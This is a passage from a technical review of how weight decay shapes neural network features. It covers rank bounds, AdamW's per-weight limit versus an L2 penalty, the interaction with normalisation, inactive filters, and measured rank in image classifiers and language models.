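A different argument applies to nonlinear networks and doesn't require training to reach a minimum. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that one training example's gradient for a fully connected layer is a matrix of rank one, so a batch of B examples changes the layer by a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay also multiplies all earlier contributions by a number below one at every step. After n steps, the layer is the sum of the recent updates, which have a combined rank of at most nB, and a remnant of the old weights that shrinks exponentially with n.

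If the norm of the layer settles down, its weights end up within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B × ln(2/ε) / (2αλ)

where α is the learning rate. The 2 in the denominator is there because Galanti and colleagues define the penalty as λ times the sum of squared weights, without the half. For a convolutional layer, the limit is multiplied by the number of image patches the filter covers.

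The formula predicts lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay. It also predicts that without decay this pressure towards low rank disappears, because old updates stay in the weights at full strength. When Galanti and colleagues measured rank in image classifiers, it changed in the predicted directions.

The limit is very loose, however. In the paper's example, with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a λ of 0.008, it is about 7,100 for a layer 10,000 units wide, even with an allowed error of 30% of the layer's norm. With a more common batch size of 128 and a λ of 0.0005, it would be about 2.4 million, far more than the width of any ordinary layer. The argument therefore explains why the three settings should matter, but not why a trained layer would have a rank of 50 rather than 500. It also doesn't show which directions survive, except that recent updates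 must have produced them.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024, *Towards Better Generalization*) derived a much smaller limit on rank for a two-layer ReLU network with one output and squared loss. They assumed that at the end of training the gradient, including the decay term, is zero for every possible batch. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the gradient at zero, so the two examples must contribute the same matrix to it. Each contribution has rank one, and the decay term has to cancel it exactly, so the first layer's weight matrix has a rank of at most one.

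This assumption is extremely strong. Each row of an example's contribution is a multiple of that example's input, so two examples with non-parallel inputs can contribute the same matrix only if both contribute zero. In that case, the weight matrix is zero.

Chen and colleagues therefore also proved an approximate version. If every batch gradient has a norm of at most ε, the weight matrix is within about 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix, where B is the batch size and λ is the strength of weight decay. In their experiment on California house prices, most batch gradients had norms below 2, and the largest was just under 12. With B = 16 and λ = 1, a gradient norm of 2 gives a bound of 64, while a random matrix of the same size whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of only about 26. The theorem is therefore too weak to explain the low ranks they measured, which appeared only at strong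 decay.

### Simplification after the training data are fitted

Decay doesn't stop when the training loss becomes small. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, analysed what it does in this later phase. In their model, each singular value s of the product matrix changes at the rate

g − λp s^(p−1), with p = 2/L

Here g is the pull from the data along that direction, and λ multiplies the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p. With three layers, the second term is proportional to s^(−1/3), so it is ten times larger for a singular value of 0.001 than for one of 1. Once the network fits its training data, g becomes small. Directions where g can no longer offset the decay disappear, while strong directions that the classifier needs remain.

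Tan and colleagues' equation treats the product matrix as if training adjusted it directly. When gradient descent adjusts the separate layers instead, decay shrinks weak and strong directions by the same fraction at each step. Decay still outweighs the data gradient in the weak directions, because that gradient is multiplied by small weights in the other layers. Wang and Jacot's proof relies on this effect.

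In this analysis, fitting and simplifying happen on different timescales. Reducing the training loss to ε takes time proportional to ln(1/ε), while bringing the spectrum of singular values within η of its final state takes time proportional to a power of 1/η. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on modular addition can fit their training data long before they do well on new examples.

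The first rate assumes that the gap between the correct class and the others keeps growing at a steady rate, and the second assumes a particular shape of the penalised loss near the point where training ends. The gaps stop growing once the weights converge, so the fast rate can only describe a limited period of training.

For ReLU networks, the result also requires that the set of units each training example activates stops changing. The network is then linear on each of those examples. Tan and colleagues didn't prove that ordinary training reaches this state.

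## How the optimiser and normalisation change the effect

The arguments so far mostly apply to networks that are trained with plain gradient descent and whose output changes when their weights shrink. Many modern networks fail one or both of these conditions. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, whose decoupled decay can act as a separate limit on each weight. Most deep networks also contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. Decay on those weights mainly changes how fast the network learns.

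"Features" here means first input coordinates, then two learned concepts (a digit and a shortcut), and finally units and directions. For AdamW, λ follows the PyTorch convention, so each step multiplies every weight by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate.

### A separate limit for each weight

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. If the gradient has little noise and changes slowly, the result is close to +1 or −1, however large or small the gradient is. With decoupled decay, the update is then roughly

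w ← (1 − αλ)w − α × sign(gradient)

If the gradient from the data keeps increasing a weight, each step adds α and decay removes αλw, so the weight stops growing at 1/λ. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient reaches the same limit as one with a large gradient. Under a coupled L2 penalty with plain gradient descent, a weight settles where λw balances the gradient from the data, so a larger gradient gives a larger weight.

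Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW uses the full training set at every step and converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss inside a box where no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. At such a point, each weight either has a gradient of zero or is at the edge of the box, where making it larger in absolute value would still reduce the loss. If the loss is convex, this point has the lowest loss in the box. The proof requires a smooth loss, a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite, and β₁ no larger than β₂, where β₁ and β₂ control how slowly Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients decay. The proof also assumes that AdamW converges, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the usual method of proving convergence doesn't work for AdamW.

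The box changes which features share weight. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated inputs with least-squares weights of 3 and 1, an L2 penalty left the participation ratio unchanged. The box instead reduces any weight above 1/λ to 1/λ.

| λ | Weights with L2 penalty | Participation ratio | Weights in AdamW's box | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 1.6 | 3, 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.67 | 1.6 | 2, 1 | 1.8 |
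| 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.6 | 1, 1 | 2 |

AdamW's decay can therefore even out the weights on unrelated inputs, which isn't always desirable. If the second input were nearly irrelevant, with a fitted weight of 0.1, both weights would be 0.1 at λ = 10.

Adam with a coupled L2 penalty doesn't produce the box. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same factor as the data gradient, so a weight whose gradients are typically 100 times larger decays about 100 times more slowly. This uneven decay may help explain why whole filters become inactive in some networks trained this way. But Xie and Li point out that if this version converges, it should reach a stationary point of the ordinary L2-penalised loss.

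*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) compares Adam, with weight decay added to the gradient, and AdamW, which applies decay separately, in a theoretical model where a network can fit either real features or noise. Both optimisers fit the noise when trained with large batches, even with well-chosen decay. With small batches, suitable decay brings the test error of both close to zero, but Adam achieves this only for a narrow range of decay strengths.

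### How close weights get to the limit

Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer on a small text collection, using the full data set at each step and λ of 1 or 2. The largest weight stayed near or below 1/λ when β₁ and β₂ were equal or were 0.9 and 0.95. It exceeded 1/λ with Adam's default values of 0.9 and 0.999. Halving the batch made little difference, but Xie and Li doubt that weights would reach 1/λ when gradients are very noisy.

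At the opposite extreme, the gradient is only noise. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated that AdamW's weights then settle at a typical size of about √(α/(2λ)). For a small language model with an ordinary learning rate of 0.0006 and λ of 0.1, that is about 0.05, compared with the box's limit of 10. Most weights in such a model may never come near that limit, so the box result is most relevant when decay is strong and noise is low.

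The shape of the limit depends on the optimiser. *Lions and Muons* (2025) shows that decay gives Lion, which uses only the signs of its averaged gradients, the same kind of box. For Muon, which makes each matrix update about the same size in every direction, the limit of 1/λ applies to each singular value of a weight matrix. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Muon by a different argument. The two-input example then applies to directions instead of inputs. If fitting the data would give singular values of 3 and 1, a limit of 1 makes them equal and raises the stable rank from 1.11 to 2. Stronger decay under Muon could thus spread a matrix over more directions, whereas the L2 arguments for deep networks predict fewer.

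### Signals spread over many inputs

A limit on the sum of squared weights confines them to a ball, where making one weight larger leaves less room for the others. A box limits each weight separately, so using one more weight doesn't reduce how large the others can be.

Suppose a signal has a total strength of 1, spread evenly over k input coordinates. Its direction then has k entries of 1/√k, whose squares sum to 1. A hidden unit's alignment with the signal is the sum of its weights multiplied by these entries. In a box of radius B, each weight can be at most B, so the largest possible alignment is

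k × B × 1/√k = B√k

If each weight is at most B in absolute value, the largest possible alignment between the weight vector and a unit-length signal spread evenly over k coordinates is B√k, which is 2B for 4 coordinates and 14B for 196. If the weight vector is instead limited to a Euclidean ball of radius R, the largest alignment is R for any k.

*Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (Treny Ortega, 2026) works through a linear example with two concepts. One is a real but noisy feature spread over four coordinates, and the other is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time. All the models below have the same training loss. The last column gives their accuracy when the shortcut points to the wrong class.

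| Constraint | Coordinates carrying the shortcut | Alignment with real feature | Alignment with shortcut | Accuracy with shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Any number | 0.49 | 0.27 | 91.9% |
| Box | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 94.3% |
| Box | 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 50.0% |

In the last row, the shortcut is spread as widely as the real feature, so the weights can align equally with both while staying inside the box. Reversing the shortcut then cancels the real feature on average.

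### A shortcut on 4 or 196 inputs

Treny Ortega tested this in a small network with 64 ReLU units and fixed output weights, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos in MNIST. Each input consisted of the 196 pixels of a shrunken image and 196 extra coordinates that carried a shortcut. The shortcut's sign matched the label on 95% of the 3,000 training images. One version put the shortcut on 4 of the extra coordinates, like a coloured patch in a corner, and the other spread it over all 196, like a faint tint. The shortcut had the same L2 norm in both versions.

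The same λ has different strengths under different optimisers, so Treny Ortega trained each method at many strengths and compared them at the same training loss, 0.10, interpolating where necessary. The results are averages over ten random seeds. "SGD in a ball" and "SGD in a box" use no weight decay. They pull the weights back inside a ball or a box after each step, and differ only in that shape.

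| Training method | Accuracy with shortcut reversed, 4 coordinates | Accuracy with shortcut reversed, 196 coordinates | Average alignment with shortcut, 4 coordinates | Average alignment with shortcut, 196 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| SGD in a ball | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Adam with L2 | 46.4% | 50.6% | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% | 0.064 | 0.144 |
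| SGD in a box | 76.4% | 20.8% | 0.063 | 0.148 |

AdamW relied on the shortcut much less than SGD with L2 when the shortcut was on 4 coordinates, and much more when it was on 196. The two versions are equivalent for SGD with L2, because one is a rotation of the other and rotation doesn't change the squared penalty. When the initial weights were rotated to match, none of SGD's 3,920 test predictions changed for any seed.

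Changing only the shape of the limit, from a ball to a box, reproduced both of AdamW's results without Adam's rescaling of gradients, which isolates the shape as the cause. Adam with L2, which has the rescaling but no box, showed no clear reversal. Its gap to SGD with L2 changed by 4.2 percentage points between the two versions (95% interval −6.3 to 14.8), so a modest effect is still possible.

The spread-out shortcut changed which information the network relied on more than which information its hidden units held. Probes could still read the digit from the hidden units on at least 97% of images without the shortcut, whichever method had trained the network. But the AdamW network's accuracy on such images was 94.3% after training with the spread-out shortcut, compared with 98.3% after training with the concentrated one. With the spread-out shortcut, its decisions depended more on a single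 concept even though its units used more input coordinates.

Stronger decay made the networks rely more on the shortcut in both the 4-coordinate and 196-coordinate versions. With AdamW, accuracy with the shortcut reversed was about 96% in both versions without decay, but at λ = 20 it was 75.0% with 4 coordinates and 31.9% with 196. Networks trained using SGD with L2 also relied more on the shortcut as the penalty grew.

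AdamW's advantage turned into a disadvantage between 9 and 25 coordinates, roughly where its average alignment with the shortcut reached 0.084, the value SGD with L2 converges to. With fewer coordinates, the box keeps the alignment below that value. At 4 coordinates, SGD in a box reached 99% of its maximum allowed alignment. AdamW reached only 57% of its nominal maximum, and none of its shortcut weights came within 10% of 1/λ, so the box describes its behaviour only loosely. In 111 of 1,800 runs, at least one weight exceeded 1/λ, by up to 26%.

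Randomly rotating only the shortcut's coordinates spread the shortcut unevenly. When the sum of the absolute entries of the shortcut's direction replaced √k, the formula predicted AdamW's disadvantage to within about half a percentage point. Randomly rotating only the digit's coordinates spread out the digit instead, and AdamW's advantage with the concentrated shortcut rose from 30 to about 44 points. After a random rotation that mixed all the coordinates, the box and the ball performed equally well, but AdamW still beat SGD with L2 by 6 to 8 points, so the box doesn't explain everything AdamW does.

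The reversal reappeared on three new selections of digits, with smaller and larger steps, and when the output weights were also trainable. It weakened or disappeared in other conditions:

- With a shortcut twice as strong, AdamW's disadvantage on 196 coordinates disappeared.
- With a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% or 80% of the time, the gaps at the same training loss shrank to at most 9 points. At a higher matched loss, where the network needed the shortcut more, the disadvantage on 196 coordinates returned.

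The experiment also used only one easy task, in which the shortcut had its own coordinates, whereas real shortcuts overlap with the object in the picture. In a deep network, later layers receive coordinates created by earlier ones, so how widely a shortcut spreads over the pixels may not matter.

### Why normalisation removes the usual penalty

Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's average input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. If every incoming weight doubles, the standard deviation also doubles and the unit's output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that an L2 penalty on these weights can't make the function simpler, because the network can reduce the penalty just by scaling the weights down.

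The scale still affects training. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, and a step of a given length also turns a short weight vector further than a long one. The speed at which the vector changes direction under SGD therefore depends on the effective learning rate

α / ‖w‖²

Decay keeps ‖w‖ small and so raises this rate. The strength of the effect follows from a balance between growth and shrinkage. Because the function ignores the length of w, the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and each step makes w slightly longer. If G is the size of the gradient when w has a norm of 1, a step adds α²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2αλ‖w‖². The two are equal when

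‖w‖² = G√(α/(2λ))

Once the weight norm of a normalised layer has settled, each step turns the weight vector by about √(2αλ) radians, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree, and quadrupling λ doubles it. (Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective rate as √(α/λ), but its formula for the norm implies √(αλ).) The angle depends only on the product of α and λ, which may be why D'Angelo and colleagues found the lowest test errors at roughly the same value of that product.

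In the same noise-driven model, AdamW's rotation per step is also proportional to √(αλ), regardless of gradient size. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that this makes all units rotate at about the same speed. Under Adam with L2, a unit with gradients eight times larger rotates half as fast. AdamW may therefore spread learning more evenly over units, but the researchers measured only rotation, not how much the network relied on each unit.

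Weight decay can still switch off some units in a network that uses normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales all the units in a layer together, so decay can shrink one unit relative to the others. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately, but a learned scale factor usually follows it. If training applies decay to that factor too, the decay can push it to zero and silence the unit.

### Tests of the learning-rate explanation

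Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested van Laarhoven's idea on image classifiers with batch normalisation in every layer except the last. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, decay raised the accuracy of one network trained with SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Almost all of the benefit came from decay on the normalised layers, where an L2 penalty shouldn't matter. They then trained a network without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had in the network with decay. The rescaling didn't change the network's predictions, only its effective learning rate afterwards. This closed almost the whole gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

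D'Angelo and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it without weight decay, using a learning rate that matched the effective rate of runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. For AdamW they calculated the effective rate by dividing the learning rate by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², because Adam already normalises the size of the gradient. The loss curves matched throughout training. This worked only with 32-bit numbers, because training without decay diverged in the 16-bit format common for large models.

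In *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using Muon on a 4.7-billion-parameter language model. One method was ordinary weight decay, and the other reset each block of weights to a fixed norm after every step. The two methods gave different losses under the same learning rate schedule. When the researchers made the second method reproduce the norms recorded under decay, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002.

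But decay can't always be replaced by a learning rate schedule. D'Angelo and colleagues object that the argument strictly requires scale invariance, which most architectures have only in part. They argue that in image classifiers, decay stops the weights from growing, which prevents the training loss from falling to zero and so keeps the gradients noisy. In their experiments, a higher product of learning rate and λ made the network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Saether, Kolic and colleagues found another effect that doesn't depend on normalisation (*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, 2026). In fully connected networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, decay above a certain strength made training settle where the loss surface was less sharply curved than the learning rate alone would predict.

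### From learning rate to features

The matching experiments compared accuracy or loss and didn't count features. The link to features comes from experiments on the learning rate. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) used no weight decay. The longer large steps kept the training loss from falling, the fewer distinct active units the networks had per input and the lower the rank of their activations. If decay acts by raising the effective learning rate, stronger decay in a normalised network should also reduce the number of active units and directions. A higher learning rate without decay should then do the same, so varying only λ can't separate the effect of shrinking the weights from that of raising the effective learning rate.

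Both kinds of effect can occur in the same network. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tracked a network with two scale-invariant layers and an output layer that was not scale-invariant, at λ between 0.01 and 0.1. Decay shrank the scale-invariant layers far more than the output layer. Shrinking the output layer's weights changes the function the network computes, so with an L2 penalty the earlier argument about sharing weight among similar features still applies to that layer. A classifier trained with stronger decay could therefore have fewer distinct units active in its hidden layers while its output layer spreads weight more evenly over the units that remain.

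## Measured rank and inactive filters at different decay strengths

In theory, weight decay can remove units and directions from a deep network, but theory rarely predicts how many. Several groups have trained the same network at different decay strengths λ and counted the units or directions that remained. In this section, "features" first means units (filters in image classifiers) and later means directions in weight matrices and activations. Very strong decay can also remove features because the network no longer fits the data, so each count should be reported with the network's error or loss.

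### Inactive filters

In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a small image classifier with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters. Batch normalisation, a learned scale factor and a ReLU followed each filter. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its scale factor was below 0.001 after training. Setting these filters to zero didn't change the test error.

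The table shows the percentage of inactive filters on CIFAR-10, with the test error in brackets. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| λ | Adam with L2 | Adam with decoupled decay | SGD with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (11.0%) | same as L2 | 0% (11.3%) |
| 0.00001 | 48% (10.7%) | not tested | 0% (10.5%) |
| 0.0001 | 70% (10.5%) | 40% (11.2%) | 0% (11.8%) |
| 0.001 | 83% (13.1%) | 90% (27.8%) | 27% (21.8%) |

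With Adam and an L2 penalty, 70% of the filters were inactive at the λ with the lowest test error, so their loss did not reduce accuracy. SGD reached the same 10.5% error with every filter active, and its filters became inactive only when decay was strong enough to harm accuracy. At λ = 0.0005, for example, 9% were inactive and the error had risen to 16.3%.

For decoupled decay, λ in this table is the fraction of each weight removed per step. At the learning rate of 0.001 that Mehta and colleagues used for Adam, a λ of 0.0001 corresponds to a weight decay setting of 0.1 in PyTorch. They also trained SGD with decoupled decay at a λ of 0.0001, so both optimisers shrank the weights by the same fraction per step. Adam left 40% of the filters inactive and had a test error of 11.2%, while SGD left none inactive and had a test error of 12.4%, so the amount of shrinkage alone can't explain the difference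 in inactive filters.

On CIFAR-100, networks trained using Adam with λ = 0.0001 fit almost equally well with L2 and decoupled decay. The training loss was 0.10 with L2 and 0.08 with decoupled decay, and the test errors were 36.6% and 36.2%. But 47% of the filters were inactive with L2, compared with 3% with decoupled decay. Deleting the inactive filters from the L2 network removed about three quarters of its convolutional weights and left the test error unchanged.

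These counts measure how many filters the network could do without, but not how evenly it relied on the rest. On CIFAR-10, about 560 filters were still active under Adam with L2 at λ = 0.0001, and their importance could have been similar or very unequal.

### Why selective filters disappear

Mehta and colleagues attribute the loss to selective filters, which respond to only a few images. A filter followed by a ReLU gets a gradient from the data only when an input activates it, but decay shrinks its weights at every step. A selective filter therefore gets the full decay and few of the updates that would offset it.

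Adam seemed to learn more selective filters than SGD. In the sixth layer, every filter trained with Adam and weak decay had a negative bias, so it responded to at most about half of its inputs. Some filters trained with SGD had positive biases and responded to more than half.

An L2 penalty leaves more filters inactive under Adam, because weights with small gradients then decay faster. In a simulation by Mehta and colleagues, a single weight with tiny random gradients shrank faster under Adam with L2 than under decoupled decay or SGD with L2, even when Adam with L2 used a smaller λ.

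If this explanation is correct, larger batches should protect selective filters, because each batch is more likely to contain an image that activates them. On CIFAR-100, increasing the batch size from 20 to 160 reduced the share of inactive filters from 57% to 29% over the same number of steps. But the larger batch also lowered the training loss from 0.69 to 0.01 and raised the test error from 35.2% to 44.3%, so the runs differed in more than how often selective filters were updated.

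Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019), in *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a cleaner comparison between Adam and AMSGrad, a version of Adam that keeps a long-term record of squared gradients. AMSGrad should therefore amplify the penalty less when gradients become small. On CIFAR-100, with L2 at λ = 0.0001, it left 13% of the filters inactive, compared with 47% for Adam. Its test error was also slightly lower. They offer the idea that Adam learns more selective filters as a secondary hypothesis that needs further study.

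The share of filters that became inactive also depended on the task's difficulty and the network's size, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to harder tasks. A version of the classifier with about a quarter as many filters had 23% of them inactive on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the full-sized version lost at most 0.2% of its filters. VGG-16, a larger classifier, lost more than 80% of its filters on CIFAR-10 but only about 7% on ImageNet, with the same optimiser and λ.

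### Rank in image classifiers and other networks

Galanti and colleagues measured the rank of the weight matrices in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They used SGD without momentum, varied one setting at a time and averaged the rank over the network's weight matrices. They computed each matrix's rank by counting the directions whose singular value was more than 0.001 times the largest.

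The average rank fell as the decay strength λ rose. Without decay, batch size had little effect on rank, as the paper's theorem about forgetting old updates predicts. Similar patterns appeared in fully connected networks, in a small vision transformer, and when SGD was used with momentum.

The threshold of 0.001 is so low that a direction right at it contributes only a millionth as much to the sum of squared weights as the strongest direction does. Galanti and colleagues plotted the singular values at several batch sizes and found a group of large values and a group of small ones. The number in each group stayed about the same, but smaller batches made the small values smaller. The measured rank can therefore fall because weak directions drop below the threshold, even if the number of strong directions doesn't change. Galanti and colleagues didn't report the same breakdown for different values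 of λ.

Galanti and colleagues also compared networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy, but batch size can also affect accuracy in ways that don't involve rank. They concluded that low rank has only a marginal effect on generalisation.

The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* covers a wider range of tasks. It trains VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum and λ of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It also uses AdamW with λ of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 to train an image generator on handwritten digits, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model.

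In all four networks, stronger decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices until the weights collapsed towards zero. The decay strength at which this happened varied with the network and task. Moderate decay could give better results on new data than no decay, and some networks still generalised at much lower rank. When the rank fell too far, performance dropped sharply. The thesis suggests that language modelling may need a higher rank than classifying images into ten classes, because a language model has to memorise facts about rare words.

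Its measure of effective rank is the entropy of the singular values divided by the matrix's rank, without first raising e to the entropy. This makes large changes look small. If a matrix went from 512 equally strong directions to 256, the entropy would fall by only 11%.

Another experiment removed singular values from networks trained with standard settings. Removing the smaller half from every matrix except the last left the loss close to its original value, while removing the larger half raised it much more. Decay may therefore be able to remove many weak directions with little effect on the output, although this experiment did not compare different values of λ.

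### Weights and activations can have different ranks

A weight matrix can contain directions that the network's activations never use. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* measures both the directions in the weights and the directions the activations use, in networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer fully connected network to predict how long a matrix multiplication takes on a graphics processor. The network predicted four timings of the same calculation, so a single direction should carry almost all the information in the targets. They used SGD with momentum and weight decay strengths λ of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001.

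The share of variation in the activations that lay outside a few leading directions fell towards zero in later layers, even without weight decay. At λ = 0.001, the strongest decay tested, the fall began in earlier layers. Only this decay strength also aligned the weights with the leading directions of the activations, and it gave the weight matrices a lower stable rank.

Networks trained with little or no decay could therefore have low-rank activations but high-rank weight matrices. One reason may be that, as in Krogh and Hertz's linear networks, weights without decay keep their initial values along directions absent from the training data. If so, decay lowers weight rank partly by removing these initial values, which had little effect on the output.

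But decay can also compress the activations. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to predict speed and steering angle from images in a driving simulator, using λ of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. With the three weaker settings, the networks reached low training and test loss, but much of the variation in their activations remained outside the two leading directions. Only λ = 0.005 compressed the later layers into two directions, one for each target. In a separate test on artificial data, λ = 0.001 also compressed the layers, but the training and test losses rose.

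### Fewer patterns, but no fewer pixels in each

An experiment on handwritten digits separates the number of patterns a classifier uses from the number of pixels in each pattern. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained small networks with a bilinear layer on MNIST in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). This layer multiplies the same input by two weight matrices, then multiplies the two results element by element, without a ReLU.

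The score for each digit can then be written exactly as

score = Σ μᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

where x is the input to the layer. Each vᵢ is an eigenvector, a direction that can be displayed as a pattern of pixels, and the eigenvalue μᵢ sets how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the score. For the digit 5, two of the strongest patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top.

Pearce and colleagues measured concentration with the participation ratio. They applied it to the eigenvalues to get an effective number of patterns, and to the pixels of the five strongest patterns to get an effective number of pixels per pattern.

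They trained the networks with AdamW and varied both λ and the amount of random noise added to the images. Stronger decay reduced the number of important patterns but had little effect on the number of pixels in each. Noise had the opposite effect, producing more patterns that each used fewer pixels. (The main text links noise to lower rank, but the appendix with these measurements reports a higher one.)

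Stronger decay concentrated the classifier on fewer directions. It did not make each pattern draw noticeably on more input coordinates, so the result doesn't support a simple version of the textbook claim. The directions that decay removed probably mattered little, since keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues describe this concentration as useful for interpretation because it leaves fewer patterns to inspect.

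### Attention matrices in language models

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports how weight decay affects rank in language models. The researchers used AdamW to pretrain Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters, with decay strength λ between 0 and 10 for the smaller Llama models and between 0 and 1 for the others.

The study measured the rank of two matrices in the attention layers. The query-key matrix helps determine which earlier words the model attends to, and the value-projection matrix determines what information it copies from them. Rank here means the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total.

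In OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, higher λ lowered the rank of both the query-key and value-projection matrices. At the common default of 0.1, both were close to full rank. At λ = 1, the rank of the query-key matrix had fallen by roughly half, but the value-projection matrix was still close to full rank. In the smaller Llama models, the rank of the value-projection matrix stayed almost constant up to λ = 1. At higher λ, it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

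Each of these matrices is the product of two others, so the two-layer formula, which penalises the sum of the singular values, helps explain their lower rank. It doesn't explain why the query-key matrices are more sensitive than the value-projection matrices, because both kinds are products of two matrices. The formula also assumes an L2 penalty, whereas these models used decoupled decay.

Lower rank didn't always mean a worse fit. Among the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, λ = 0.6 gave the lowest validation loss, even though the query-key rank was lower than at 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, the default of λ = 0.1 was better, with a validation loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.

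The same λ can also produce different ranks. At λ = 0.1, the attention matrices generally had lower rank in the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter than in those trained on 20. The researchers suspect that a different learning rate schedule caused this, since a fully trained OLMo-2 model with the usual schedule had nearly full-rank matrices after even longer training.

In the same study, linear probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or sorted news articles into four topics, tended to be more accurate with stronger decay, even as the query-key matrices lost rank.

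Models with more accurate probes also tended to do better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, because changing λ altered the rank, the activations and overfitting together. The probes tested only two concepts, so they can't show whether the total number of readable concepts rose or fell.

### Rank and the number of concepts

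If a weight matrix has rank r, its output depends on only r independent combinations of its inputs. Low rank therefore limits how many input directions a layer can rely on, although skip connections can carry information around the layer.

But with superposition, r dimensions can represent more than r concepts if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three concepts as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation and that concept's arrow, then applies a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1. The other two dot products are −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The next layer can identify all three concepts, although the matrix that produced the activations has a rank of only 2.

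One concept can also take up several directions. When Pearce and colleagues trained their digit classifier on images shifted by up to about seven pixels, it learned similar patterns at several positions and its rank rose. A person might count these patterns as one concept, such as "horizontal stroke", but the network used a separate direction for each position.

Memorisation can also raise the rank. In the thesis's experiments, fully connected networks trained on random labels had much higher effective rank in their middle layers than those trained on the true labels. The extra directions helped the networks memorise individual images, since there is no general concept to learn from random labels. If decay removes such directions, the rank can fall without the network losing any concept that would help on new data.

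Finally, the rank of a late layer may mainly reflect the number of outputs. The driving network needed only two directions near its output because it predicted two numbers, speed and steering angle. Its last layers could have the same rank whether earlier layers calculated those numbers from lane markings alone or also from other cars and traffic lights.

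## What happens when influential units are removed

If a classifier trained with light weight decay depends on a few influential features, removing its most influential units should reduce its accuracy more than the same removal would in a classifier trained with strong weight decay. Counts of inactive filters and measurements of rank can't test this, because they don't measure how much a network relies on the units and directions that remain.

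A direct test would change only the weight decay coefficient λ and then remove units in order of influence. None of the experiments below does both. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, where they compared networks trained with and without weight decay but removed units at random.

"Features" here means units, apart from one experiment on input coordinates and one on single weights. The discussion of language models also involves directions.

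### What a direct test would need

The experimenter would train the same classifier at several values of λ, with several random seeds for each. The networks would be compared at equal training loss, because very strong decay can stop a network from fitting the data. In networks with normalisation layers, an extra run without decay but with a matching effective learning rate would show whether shrinking the weights matters apart from its effect on the effective learning rate.

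The next step is to rank the units in each layer by how much the loss rises when each one is removed, then remove them from the top down and plot accuracy. Loss is better than accuracy for ranking units because removing one of several copies of a signal usually changes the loss a little even if no prediction changes. The ranking also needs updating after each removal, because removing the last copy of a signal raises the loss far more than removing the first.

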